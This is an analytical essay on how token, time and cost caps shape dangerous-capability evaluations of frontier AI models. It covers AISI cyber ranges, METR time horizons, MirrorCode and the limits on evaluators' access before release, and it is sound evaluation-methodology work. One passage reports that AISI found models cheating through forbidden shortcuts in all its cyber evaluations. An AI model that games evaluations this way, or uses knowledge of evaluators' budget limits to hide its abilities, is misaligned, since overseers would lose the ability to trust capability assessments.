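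Reach improved on all six remaining benchmarks, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the hacking tasks. On those two and TerminalBench, the newer models improved mainly on harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but McFadyen and colleagues found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so the efficiency comparison could penalize them for being able to do more. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only tasks that every model could solve, they found much the same pattern.

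Newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, rather than by using fewer tokens. Harder tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed token cap that was generous for last year's model may hide much of what this year's model can do. AISI finds that its estimate of how fast time horizons grow also depends on the cap.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model will complete every hazardous task an older one could.

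### Longer attempts and more attempts

Extra inference improves HealthBench results when it is spent on more attempts rather than longer ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten attempts and counted the best result, average success rose from 50% to 78%, the largest gain on any of the five benchmarks. The same split raised success by 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 on SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator who looked only at long runs on HealthBench would miss this large gain, which is available if someone can pick out the best of ten answers.

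Splitting the budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt is still long enough to make progress. On HealthBench, ten attempts were better than one once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens. The crossover came between 5 million and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 million and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. These thresholds fit the kind of work involved, since a medical answer takes little preparation, whereas an agent that restarts a software task has to read the code again.

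On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget among several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt at the same total cost. Testing with many short attempts may have suited older models but could understate what newer ones can do.

Models can also use the budget to submit more answers within one attempt. Compared with the first submission alone, repeated submissions added between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. Allowing a few extra answers is an easy way to raise scores, but whether it is realistic depends on how many tries a misuser would get.

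### Attacks on simulated networks

A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill, but a real attack on a company takes many steps across many machines, and an early error can waste everything that follows. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must work through from beginning to end.

Its first study of this kind tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two ranges, The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special technical skill to get this improvement. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, with no visible plateau.

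With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps of the attack in The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the same model averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. The larger budget added about six steps, an increase of about 60%, but Opus 4.6 still completed only half of the attack on average. Model progress had made a bigger difference, since GPT-4o averaged only 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens.

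AISI found that Mythos Preview did considerably better at the 100-million-token limit. In April 2026 it became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. It did not finish the industrial range, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. That failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

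A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with confidence. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress, because no earlier model had finished that test.

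The first study found no plateau, which is compatible with the plateaus that McFadyen and colleagues found on The Last Ones for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The first study described a trend across models, while McFadyen and colleagues examined each model's last doubling of the budget, from 50 million to 100 million tokens. Five attempts at a 32-step attack give 160 possible steps, each worth 0.6 points, which is more than the threshold for a plateau allows. So a model counts as flat only if none of its five attempts completed another step in the second half of the budget. One model can easily be flat by this measure even if others are still improving.

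The two models' performance probably levelled off for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early and couldn't use the remaining tokens. Mythos Preview completed most of the steps, and a run that has finished all 32 can't improve further. AISI had found an earlier version of Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues used the newer one. The newer version's plateau may therefore reflect the length of the test more than the limits of the model. Sonnet 4.5's plateau is better evidence that more tokens alone wouldn't have helped with that scaffold.

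Weaker models do seem to reach limits that a larger budget doesn't overcome. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's curve flattening early, while those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens. AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, so its behaviour beyond that is unknown. AISI also tested open-weight models on The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens and ten runs each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. Without better elicitation, a budget of 100 million tokens was not enough for GLM-5.2 to match Opus 4.6.

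### Zero Energy

By late 2026, AISI needed a harder range. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a range with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, after an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol did not break in on any of its runs.

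Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, in addition to applying known techniques. AISI hadn't seen this behavior before in its ranges. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions.

The runs took a lot of time and money by the standards of earlier tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

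| Model | Successful runs | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The headline figure of five hours comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At least half of its successful runs cost $168 or more. The most expensive run in AISI's March tests cost less than $60. If AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run at $60, it would have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes, assuming the model worked the same way under the lower cap.

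A budget cap would also have changed the comparison between the two models. With enough budget, both succeeded in every run, so GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage was in speed and cost rather than reliability. With a cap of $200 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half.

These figures come from successful runs, and they don't give a full scaling curve for any model or show why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability, even though two related models succeeded on the same range.

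Zero Energy was easier than a real company network in some important ways. It had automated security controls, but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login credentials, they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. As Thesis9 explains, AISI plans to test the next version both from outside the network and from an existing foothold, which would separate breaking in from moving around afterwards. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get them to do.

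Other differences are harder to weigh. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer weaknesses to exploit but also less to search through. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, and that seems right for the abilities the range tested. But the models could do worse against a defended company, because the test included no active defenders.

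### Hazards without a measured curve

The sweeps above cover hacking, software, mathematics, exam questions and medical conversations. None measures success on tasks involved in making biological or chemical weapons, or on open-ended AI research. The gap is especially serious for biology, where a few answers produced with large budgets could matter more than millions produced with small ones.

It would be risky to assume that capability in biology rises with the inference budget as it does in another field. AISI found the strongest gains where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and expects weaker ones where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. Much laboratory work gives slow feedback, since a researcher may wait days to learn whether a procedure worked. But in some computational biology tasks, a program can test a design within minutes, and extra inference might improve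 results there much as it does in hacking. A single curve for biology would probably average over both kinds of task.

HealthBench is a poor substitute for a biological test, although it may seem the closest one because it concerns medicine. It grades conversations against physicians' criteria, and nobody has established why its curve is flat. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many fields, but the models answered its questions without tools, so its results are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a long research task. Evaluators who want to defend a small budget for a biological test will have to vary the budget on that test, with the tools and feedback that a misuser could get.

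## Caps on steps, tokens and time in tests of long tasks

To measure success at different budgets, evaluators have to decide what to limit. AISI lists four common caps, on steps, tokens, time and spending. Each restricts a different kind of agent, and all are more likely to interrupt a long task than a short one.

### What each cap penalises

A step cap ends the run after a set number of passes through the agent's loop. It disadvantages agents that take many small actions, such as opening files one at a time, but barely limits agents that reason at length before each command. Spending under a step cap can therefore vary widely. AISI reports that under Irregular's 1,000-turn limit, the average run cost less than $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few.

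A token cap works against agents with long histories. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and the scaffold resends the whole history every time. After $n$ steps the model has read about

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) \approx 1{,}000\,n^2 \text{ tokens.}$$

A cap of 2.5 million tokens then allows 50 steps and a cap of 50 million allows about 224, so twenty times the tokens gives only about 4.5 times the steps. Compaction keeps the history from growing without limit, which makes the number of steps rise roughly in proportion to the tokens.

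A wall-clock limit can end a run even if the agent spent most of the time waiting for a slow provider or a long computation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report exactly how long agents take, because this varies so much with the provider and the set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the infrastructure hosting a test could by itself shift coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have cut off more than half of its successes. But a time limit does little to restrain a system that runs copies of itself in parallel, since ten copies can use ten times as many tokens in the same hour.

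A money cap can cover more than inference. Agents in METR's test of the expenditure horizon could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The expenditure horizon is the budget above which a human achieves more than an agent for the same money. The agents had to speed up the training of a small language model, so they could spend the money on reasoning or on experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress even with that budget.

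A spending cap is the easiest to compare with what a misuser could afford. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs, because prices change.

### When a timeout looks like a plateau

When a run has more than one cap, the cap that stops it may not be the one on the graph. Suppose evaluators allow 50 million tokens and 10 hours, and the agent uses about 2 million tokens an hour. The time limit stops every unfinished run near 20 million tokens. If the evaluators plot success against tokens up to 50 million, the curve is flat from 20 million onwards because no run gets past that point. Doubling the token cap wouldn't change the curve, so the evaluators could conclude that more inference doesn't help, even though doubling the time limit might raise the success rate.

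A flat stretch in scores as the budget grows is evidence of a plateau only if many runs were still working on the task. Evaluators can let readers check this by reporting how many runs were still active at each budget and which limit ended the others.

Some plateaus are real, and Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests that they depend on how much compute a model used per task in training. A model that learned to reason with at most 100,000 tokens may gain nothing from a million. Tillman thinks this was true of early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Other models keep improving far beyond the budgets used in their training, an ability he calls compute extrapolation. He believes AI developers began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

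Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus among models from every release period he examined, so the newer pattern may not be universal. But outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used per task in training, so they can't tell in advance which kind of model they are testing. An old model's plateau is therefore a poor reason to keep the same cap for a new one.

### Why caps cut off the longest tasks first

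In AISI's comparison of software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve a task grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled human would take:

$$T(h) = c\,h^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

where $h$ is the human time in hours and $c$ is the number of tokens an hour-long task needs. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice the tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

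For example, suppose an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens, and count a week as 40 working hours:

| Human time | Tokens at exponent 0.7 | Tokens at exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 million | 1 million |
| 8 hours | 4.3 million | 8 million |
| 40 hours | 13 million | 40 million |

On these figures, a cap of 2.5 million tokens rules out every task longer than about 2.5 to 3.7 hours, however capable the model is. An evaluator who sees the model succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones could easily conclude that it can't handle long tasks. A cap set at the minimum would also be too low, because the minimum is the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed, and most attempts need more.

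The estimate of 40 million tokens for a week's work may be far too low, so it would be unwise to treat it as a safe upper limit. AISI also gives round figures of millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for week-long work. A rise from 1 million to 1 billion over a 40-fold increase in human time implies an exponent of about 1.9, nearly twice the top of the fitted range. The fitted line may be too flat because the data include only tasks that some agent solved, which could exclude the long tasks that need the most tokens if every run on them hit its cap. The round figures may also describe typical runs instead of those that used the fewest tokens.

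Human time is also only a rough guide to token use across different kinds of task. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow hacking tasks on every attempt, using at most 2.5 million tokens each time. Those tasks take an expert 8 to 12 hours. The Last Ones, a network attack that takes an expert roughly 20 hours, needed at least 30 million. If tokens grew in proportion to human time (an exponent of 1), going from 12 hours to 20 would multiply them by 1.7, but here they rose at least twelvefold. A network attack may need more tokens per human hour because the agent has to explore many machines and keep track of what it finds.

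Results for GPT-5.5 show the effect of a cap more directly. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

### Time horizons at different caps

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. To estimate it, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the time a task takes a human. One way to write such a curve is

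$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + (h/h_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, which AISI uses, is the task length at which $p$ equals 0.8. If $\beta$ is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A cap makes models fail some long tasks they would otherwise complete, which lowers the success curve for longer tasks and shortens the estimated horizon. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same change raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

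With 20 times the token budget, the agents' horizons rose only six- or sevenfold. The fitted exponents imply that the agents would have completed tasks at least 20 times as long if tokens had been the only obstacle. Tokens were therefore one of several limits, and the agents probably failed many long tasks for other reasons.

The token cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that rate also held for the past year's models, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months, and horizons would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. A government that planned around the slower trend could have much less time to prepare than it expected.

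This effect is large compared with other sources of error in the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A cap that changed every model's horizon by the same factor would also not affect the doubling time. AISI's caps did affect it because a small budget reduces newer models' horizons more than older models'.

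### How the fit treats runs that hit the cap

AISI says it fits a penalised logistic model to "token-censored success rates". This presumably means that a run counts as a success at a given budget only if it succeeded within that budget. If so, a run that was still making progress at 2.5 million tokens counts the same as one the agent had abandoned.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an eight-hour task. Four succeed, three hit the cap, and three stop by themselves without a solution. The fit would use a success rate of 40%. If all three interrupted runs would have succeeded with more tokens, the rate without the cap would be 70%. The fitted curve doesn't show this range, so evaluators should report the share of runs that hit the cap at each task length. A statistical model that treated those runs as unfinished could estimate the success rate without the cap, but it would need assumptions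 about how the runs would have continued.

If a model solves almost every task, the data don't show where its success would start to fall, and an ordinary fit can produce an absurdly long horizon. The penalty in the fit discourages such extreme curves, but it also means the estimate depends partly on the penalty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in a similar adjustment lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

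AISI's 14-hour figure needs the same caution. The longest task in its narrow suite took 12 hours, so unless AISI had added longer ones, the 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models attempted. There is good evidence for the direction of the change, but not for the exact figure.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, the rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours with a larger budget was a substantial gain.

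### METR's limits

METR makes six runs at each task in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite and ends a run when it reaches a token or time limit. METR's description of the method doesn't give either limit or show how success varies with tokens, so readers can't tell whether larger limits would raise the time horizons. Staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. This should catch a model that ran out on many tasks, though the check's value depends on what METR counts as enough.

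The 1.1 suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the work to harder tasks. Some of these tasks would take humans far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AISI's exponents imply that a task ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times the tokens. A limit that suited the old tasks could therefore lower results on the new ones, where accurate measurement matters most.

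### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10, even on tasks that would take a human weeks. Epoch AI and METR set much larger budgets for their MirrorCode benchmark, in which an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly. The 25 target programs include cryptography tools and bioinformatics software.

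Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 cap would have ended the run after about 4% of the spending, and the result would have looked like a plain failure. (The original program is public, so the model may have seen its code in training. But models also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorised.)

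The original study set no time limit and allowed each attempt up to a billion tokens, except on the largest programs, which had a different budget. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, which can be more restrictive for the slowest runs. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's time limit would have stopped it little more than a third of the way through, probably with most of its tokens unspent.

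Failure after hundreds of dollars of work is better evidence of a limit in the model or scaffold than failure after $10. When the benchmark appeared, every model failed the most complex tasks, and Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

### Cost per success

Very long runs can also waste money, so evaluators need a way to decide when to stop. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which includes the money spent on failed runs. On one of its challenges, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost $224. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge like this as practically solved.

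On another challenge, the model succeeded in about 4.2% of runs, and the cost per success, including failed runs, was $965. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs. Most of the money went into failures that continued towards a limit of 1,000 iterations. If every success had come within, say, $10, stopping all runs at $10 would have cut the cost per success to about $240.

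The best place to stop depends on how the number of successes grows with the cap. Suppose evaluators run two hacking tasks 100 times each. To keep the arithmetic simple, charge every run for its full cap:

| Cap per run | Successes on task A | Successes on task B | Cost per success, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 0 | $200 |
| $5 | 10 | 0 | $100 |
| $10 | 25 | 0 | $80 |
| $20 | 32 | 0 | $125 |
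| $50 | 40 | 5 | $222 |

The cost per success falls as the cap increases to $10 and rises at higher caps. AISI and Irregular found the same U shape on difficult challenges. AISI suggests that finding the lowest point helps evaluators avoid overspending.

For a hazard assessment, though, the lowest point can be the wrong place to set the cap. In the example it is $10, and with a $10 cap the evaluators wouldn't find out that the model can do task B. With a $50 cap, a success on task B costs $1,000 on average. If task A is defacing a website and task B is taking control of a power company's network, the $10 cap is efficient but measures only the less important ability. A criminal group that needs to succeed once at task B wouldn't care that the same money could have bought more successes at task A.

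The cheapest cap can also mislead about a single task. An attacker who gets only one try at task A would prefer a 40% chance at $50 to a 25% chance at $10. Irregular similarly recommends its measure mainly for attackers who can retry or choose among many targets, and says the chance of success matters more when detection has serious consequences.

The $10 cap is informative about an attacker who can keep retrying task A, because that attacker would also save money by abandoning long runs and starting again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents on open-ended tasks improved quickly at first, then fell behind independent attempts that used the same number of tokens. Evaluators can therefore use a high cap to find out which tasks are possible, then use the same runs to calculate what each success would cost if runs were stopped earlier.

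If no run succeeds, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before giving up. That total also gives a rough lower bound on the average cost of a success. If $n$ independent attempts all fail and $n$ is large, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If those attempts cost $X$ in total, the average cost per success is therefore at least about $X/3$. For example, spending $10,000 without a success suggests a cost above roughly $3,300. This bound applies only to the cap, scaffold and model tested, and a longer run might solve the task for less.

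### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on a different rule for choosing a cap. It wants to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Suppose a model solves 70 tasks with 10 million tokens, 76 with 50 million and the same 76 with 100 million. The 10-million-token budget is too small to show what the model can do, while 50 million looks sufficient for that set of tasks.

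This rule suits hazard assessments better than choosing the cap with the lowest cost per success, because it counts a newly solved task even if the task is expensive and the model rarely succeeds at it. In the invented example above, evaluators would go past $10 to at least $50. They would then need to test a higher cap, since the model first solved task B at the highest cap tested. But reach can stop rising while reliability continues to improve, so evaluators who worry about an attacker with only one chance also need to track the success rate.

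Reach can also stop rising because the test has no harder tasks left, as happened with Mythos Preview on AISI's narrow suite at 2.5 million tokens. That doesn't make 2.5 million tokens enough to measure the model's hacking ability. A budget is informative only if the test includes enough tasks that the model still fails for new successes to show up. Six tasks of eight hours or more are very few for this purpose.

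Finding the smallest sufficient cap takes more compute than using it, because evaluators have to test larger caps to confirm that the model gets no further. They could run this check on a sample of the hardest tasks and give shorter tasks a smaller cap, but they would have to repeat the check for each new model.

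## Limits on evaluators' time and compute before release

Checking that an inference cap is high enough takes many long runs, which evaluators must finish before launch if they want to influence the release. Outside evaluators often get the model only days before the public does. They are also limited by the developer's rate limits (how many tokens an account may use per minute), a small staff and infrastructure that sometimes fails, and they have to prevent hacking agents from attacking real targets. On most current hacking tests, these constraints are likely to limit evaluators before the cost of inference does.

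### The cost of a test campaign

The inference bill for a test campaign is a simple product:

$$C = T \times k \times s \times v \times c,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks, $k$ the attempts at each task, $s$ the number of scaffolds, $v$ the number of model versions and $c$ the average cost of a run. With one scaffold and one version, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed would cost 71 × 5 × $10, or $3,550 per model, at AISI's average price for runs capped at 50 million tokens. (The $10 average comes from a subset of AISI's tasks, so this is approximate.) Even at $60 a run, more than AISI's most expensive run cost, the bill would be only $21,300.

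Five attempts per task is a minimal evaluation. It gives a decent average over the whole suite, with a standard error of at most 2.7 percentage points, but only weak evidence about any single task. If a model solves a task half the time, the standard error from five attempts is 22 points, and halving it takes twenty attempts. A model that solves a task one time in twenty will fail all five attempts 77% of the time, and evaluators would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

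Careful evaluators also try several scaffolds, since a poor one can make a strong model look weak. And they may need to test several versions of the model, such as an early snapshot from training, the final model and a variant that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The table shows how these choices multiply. Its last column assumes an invented rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute and that every run uses its full 50 million tokens, so it shows the longest the runs could take at that limit.

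| Campaign | Runs | Cost at $10 a run | Days at the rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 tasks, 5 attempts each | 355 | $3,550 | 6 |
| 20 attempts each | 1,420 | $14,200 | 25 |
| 20 attempts, 3 scaffolds | 4,260 | $42,600 | 74 |
| 20 attempts, 3 scaffolds, 3 versions | 12,780 | $127,800 | 222 |

Harder tasks cost more per run. A few of Irregular's challenges cost nearly $100 a run, and at that price the largest campaign would cost about $1.3 million. At GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 a run, a dozen Zero Energy runs would cost about $5,100, more than the whole 355-run campaign.

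The price also depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a comparison of agents on long AI research tasks, estimated a mean inference cost per task of $89.90 for Opus 4.7 and $3.90 for LongCat-2.0, a 23-fold difference. GPT-5.5 scored almost as well as Opus 4.7 at an estimated $16.50 per task. Unlike customers, evaluators can't save money by choosing a cheaper model, because they have to test the one that is about to be released.

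Short tasks are much cheaper. *SecProbe* (2026), a test of how well coding agents handle software vulnerabilities, budgets about $5,000 to run 353 tasks once with each combination of nine models and two scaffolds, or 6,354 runs at about 79 cents each. At AISI's $10 a run, the same number of runs would cost about $63,500.

Evaluators can save money by using more tokens and runs on some tasks than on others. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it allowed 50 million tokens per run on its practitioner and expert tasks but only 2.5 million on the easier ones. Starting with GPT-5, it had also cut runs on the easier tasks from ten to five. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. *SecProbe* similarly shrinks later batches of tasks and creates new tasks at the difficulty levels where more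 evidence is needed.

These methods are better for estimating an average than for finding a rare success. Ten failures in a row on a hazardous task can look like a stable result, but a model that succeeds one time in twenty would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time. Evaluators who use these methods to assess hazards should set a minimum number of attempts on the tasks that matter most.

### Why time often runs out before money

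At the table's rate limit, a week of access is enough for only the smallest campaign. The largest could take 222 days. Even if its average run used only a fifth of its token budget, the campaign would take 44 days, though a well-funded institute could probably afford the $127,800 cost. The developer could shorten the wait by raising the rate limit, but this would tie up chips it might prefer to use for customers or training.

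Other delays remain however much compute the developer provides. Evaluators can run many attempts in parallel, but this doesn't make any single attempt faster. They usually need several rounds, because the first often exposes a broken tool or a badly written prompt. If each round takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, and staff need another day to check the results, evaluators can finish two rounds in a week and ten in four weeks. They couldn't finish the 19-day MirrorCode run in a week, or repeat it within four weeks.

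Long runs are also more likely to crash. If the infrastructure has a chance $q$ of failing in any hour, a run of $h$ hours finishes undisturbed with probability

$$(1-q)^h.$$

One of GPT-6 Astra's twelve Zero Energy runs ended early because of an infrastructure problem, which EconoTimes describes as unrelated to the test. One fault in about 500 hours (twelve runs at the median length) suggests a failure rate of roughly 0.2% an hour, though a single fault is very little evidence for a rate. At that rate, a 42.6-hour run would finish without interruption about 92% of the time, but a 19-day run only about 40%. Evaluators who save a run's state can resume it after a crash. Still, AISI expects that test environments will have to support stable, long-running sessions, and a team that discovers an infrastructure weakness during a one-week window has little time to fix it.

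Evaluators also have to keep technical faults from affecting the score. McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to the model to 90 minutes and repeated every attempt in which a call timed out. This protected their results, but a team close to a release date may not have time for the repeats.

Staff time is harder to expand than compute. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models in about two years, an average of at least one every three and a half weeks. If every test had taken four weeks, some would have had to overlap. A range like Zero Energy also takes months to build, so evaluators have to prepare their hardest tests long before they see the model.

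Evaluators also have to check what the agents did. At 15 minutes per transcript, one person would need more than two working weeks to read all 355 runs of the smallest campaign. Skipping this check is risky because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that gets the answer by a forbidden shortcut hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators decide which parts of a transcript to examine closely, which should save some of this time.

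The limit evaluators reach first depends on the test. With a suite of ready-made tasks at $10 a run, they will probably reach the rate limit or the launch date first. If the hazard is new and no test exists, the first limit is staff time, because a bigger inference budget can't shorten the months of work needed to build one. Money is most likely to be the main constraint when evaluators want many repeats of tasks that cost hundreds of dollars each.

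### What access evaluators get, and for how long

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of outside evaluators' access: what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before.

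| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and outputs, including from versions without safety training | Minimal, such as the system prompt | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and the probabilities of output tokens | Substantial, such as sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | The model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as the scaffold's design and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

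The kind of access evaluators have affects how much they can learn from a given budget. Some get no access before release and have to test the public product, whose safeguards can hide what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues write that rate limits on the public version may also prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. Evaluators who can test a version without safety training avoid many refusals. A refusal could end a 50-million-token run after a few thousand tokens and make the model look incapable.

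Better access to a model can partly make up for a shorter test. If evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, they can estimate its performance from fewer samples. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the right answer may be all they need. It helps much less with long agent tasks, which evaluators still have to run. In a two-day attack on a network, for example, success depends on thousands of choices and on how the network responds to them.

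Information about the developer's scaffold could save more time, since outside evaluators wouldn't have to find a good set-up by trial and error. But evaluators need time to use the information, and Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed information is less useful when the test period is short.

In practice the periods range from no access before release to more than 20 business days at the upper end of the scale, although Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the second case, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week. On time alone, that falls well short of even the lowest of the three levels. (These are public reports, and companies may have given some evaluators more time without announcing it.)

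According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They can run existing tests with basic prompts, but they typically can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. These limits are especially damaging to measurements at high budgets. Evaluators could start a hundred long runs on the first day of a one-week window, but if the results suggested a fault in the scaffold, they would have little chance to change it and try again.

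A longer evaluation period delays the launch, and a model provided four weeks early may differ from the version the developer releases. Such differences can matter. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one ever finished Cooling Tower. Developers can reduce the problem by giving evaluators an early version for the slow work of building scaffolds and finding a sufficient cap, then the final version for a shorter set of confirming runs.

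### Legal duties on time and resources

According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to provide evaluators with adequate resources, and treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

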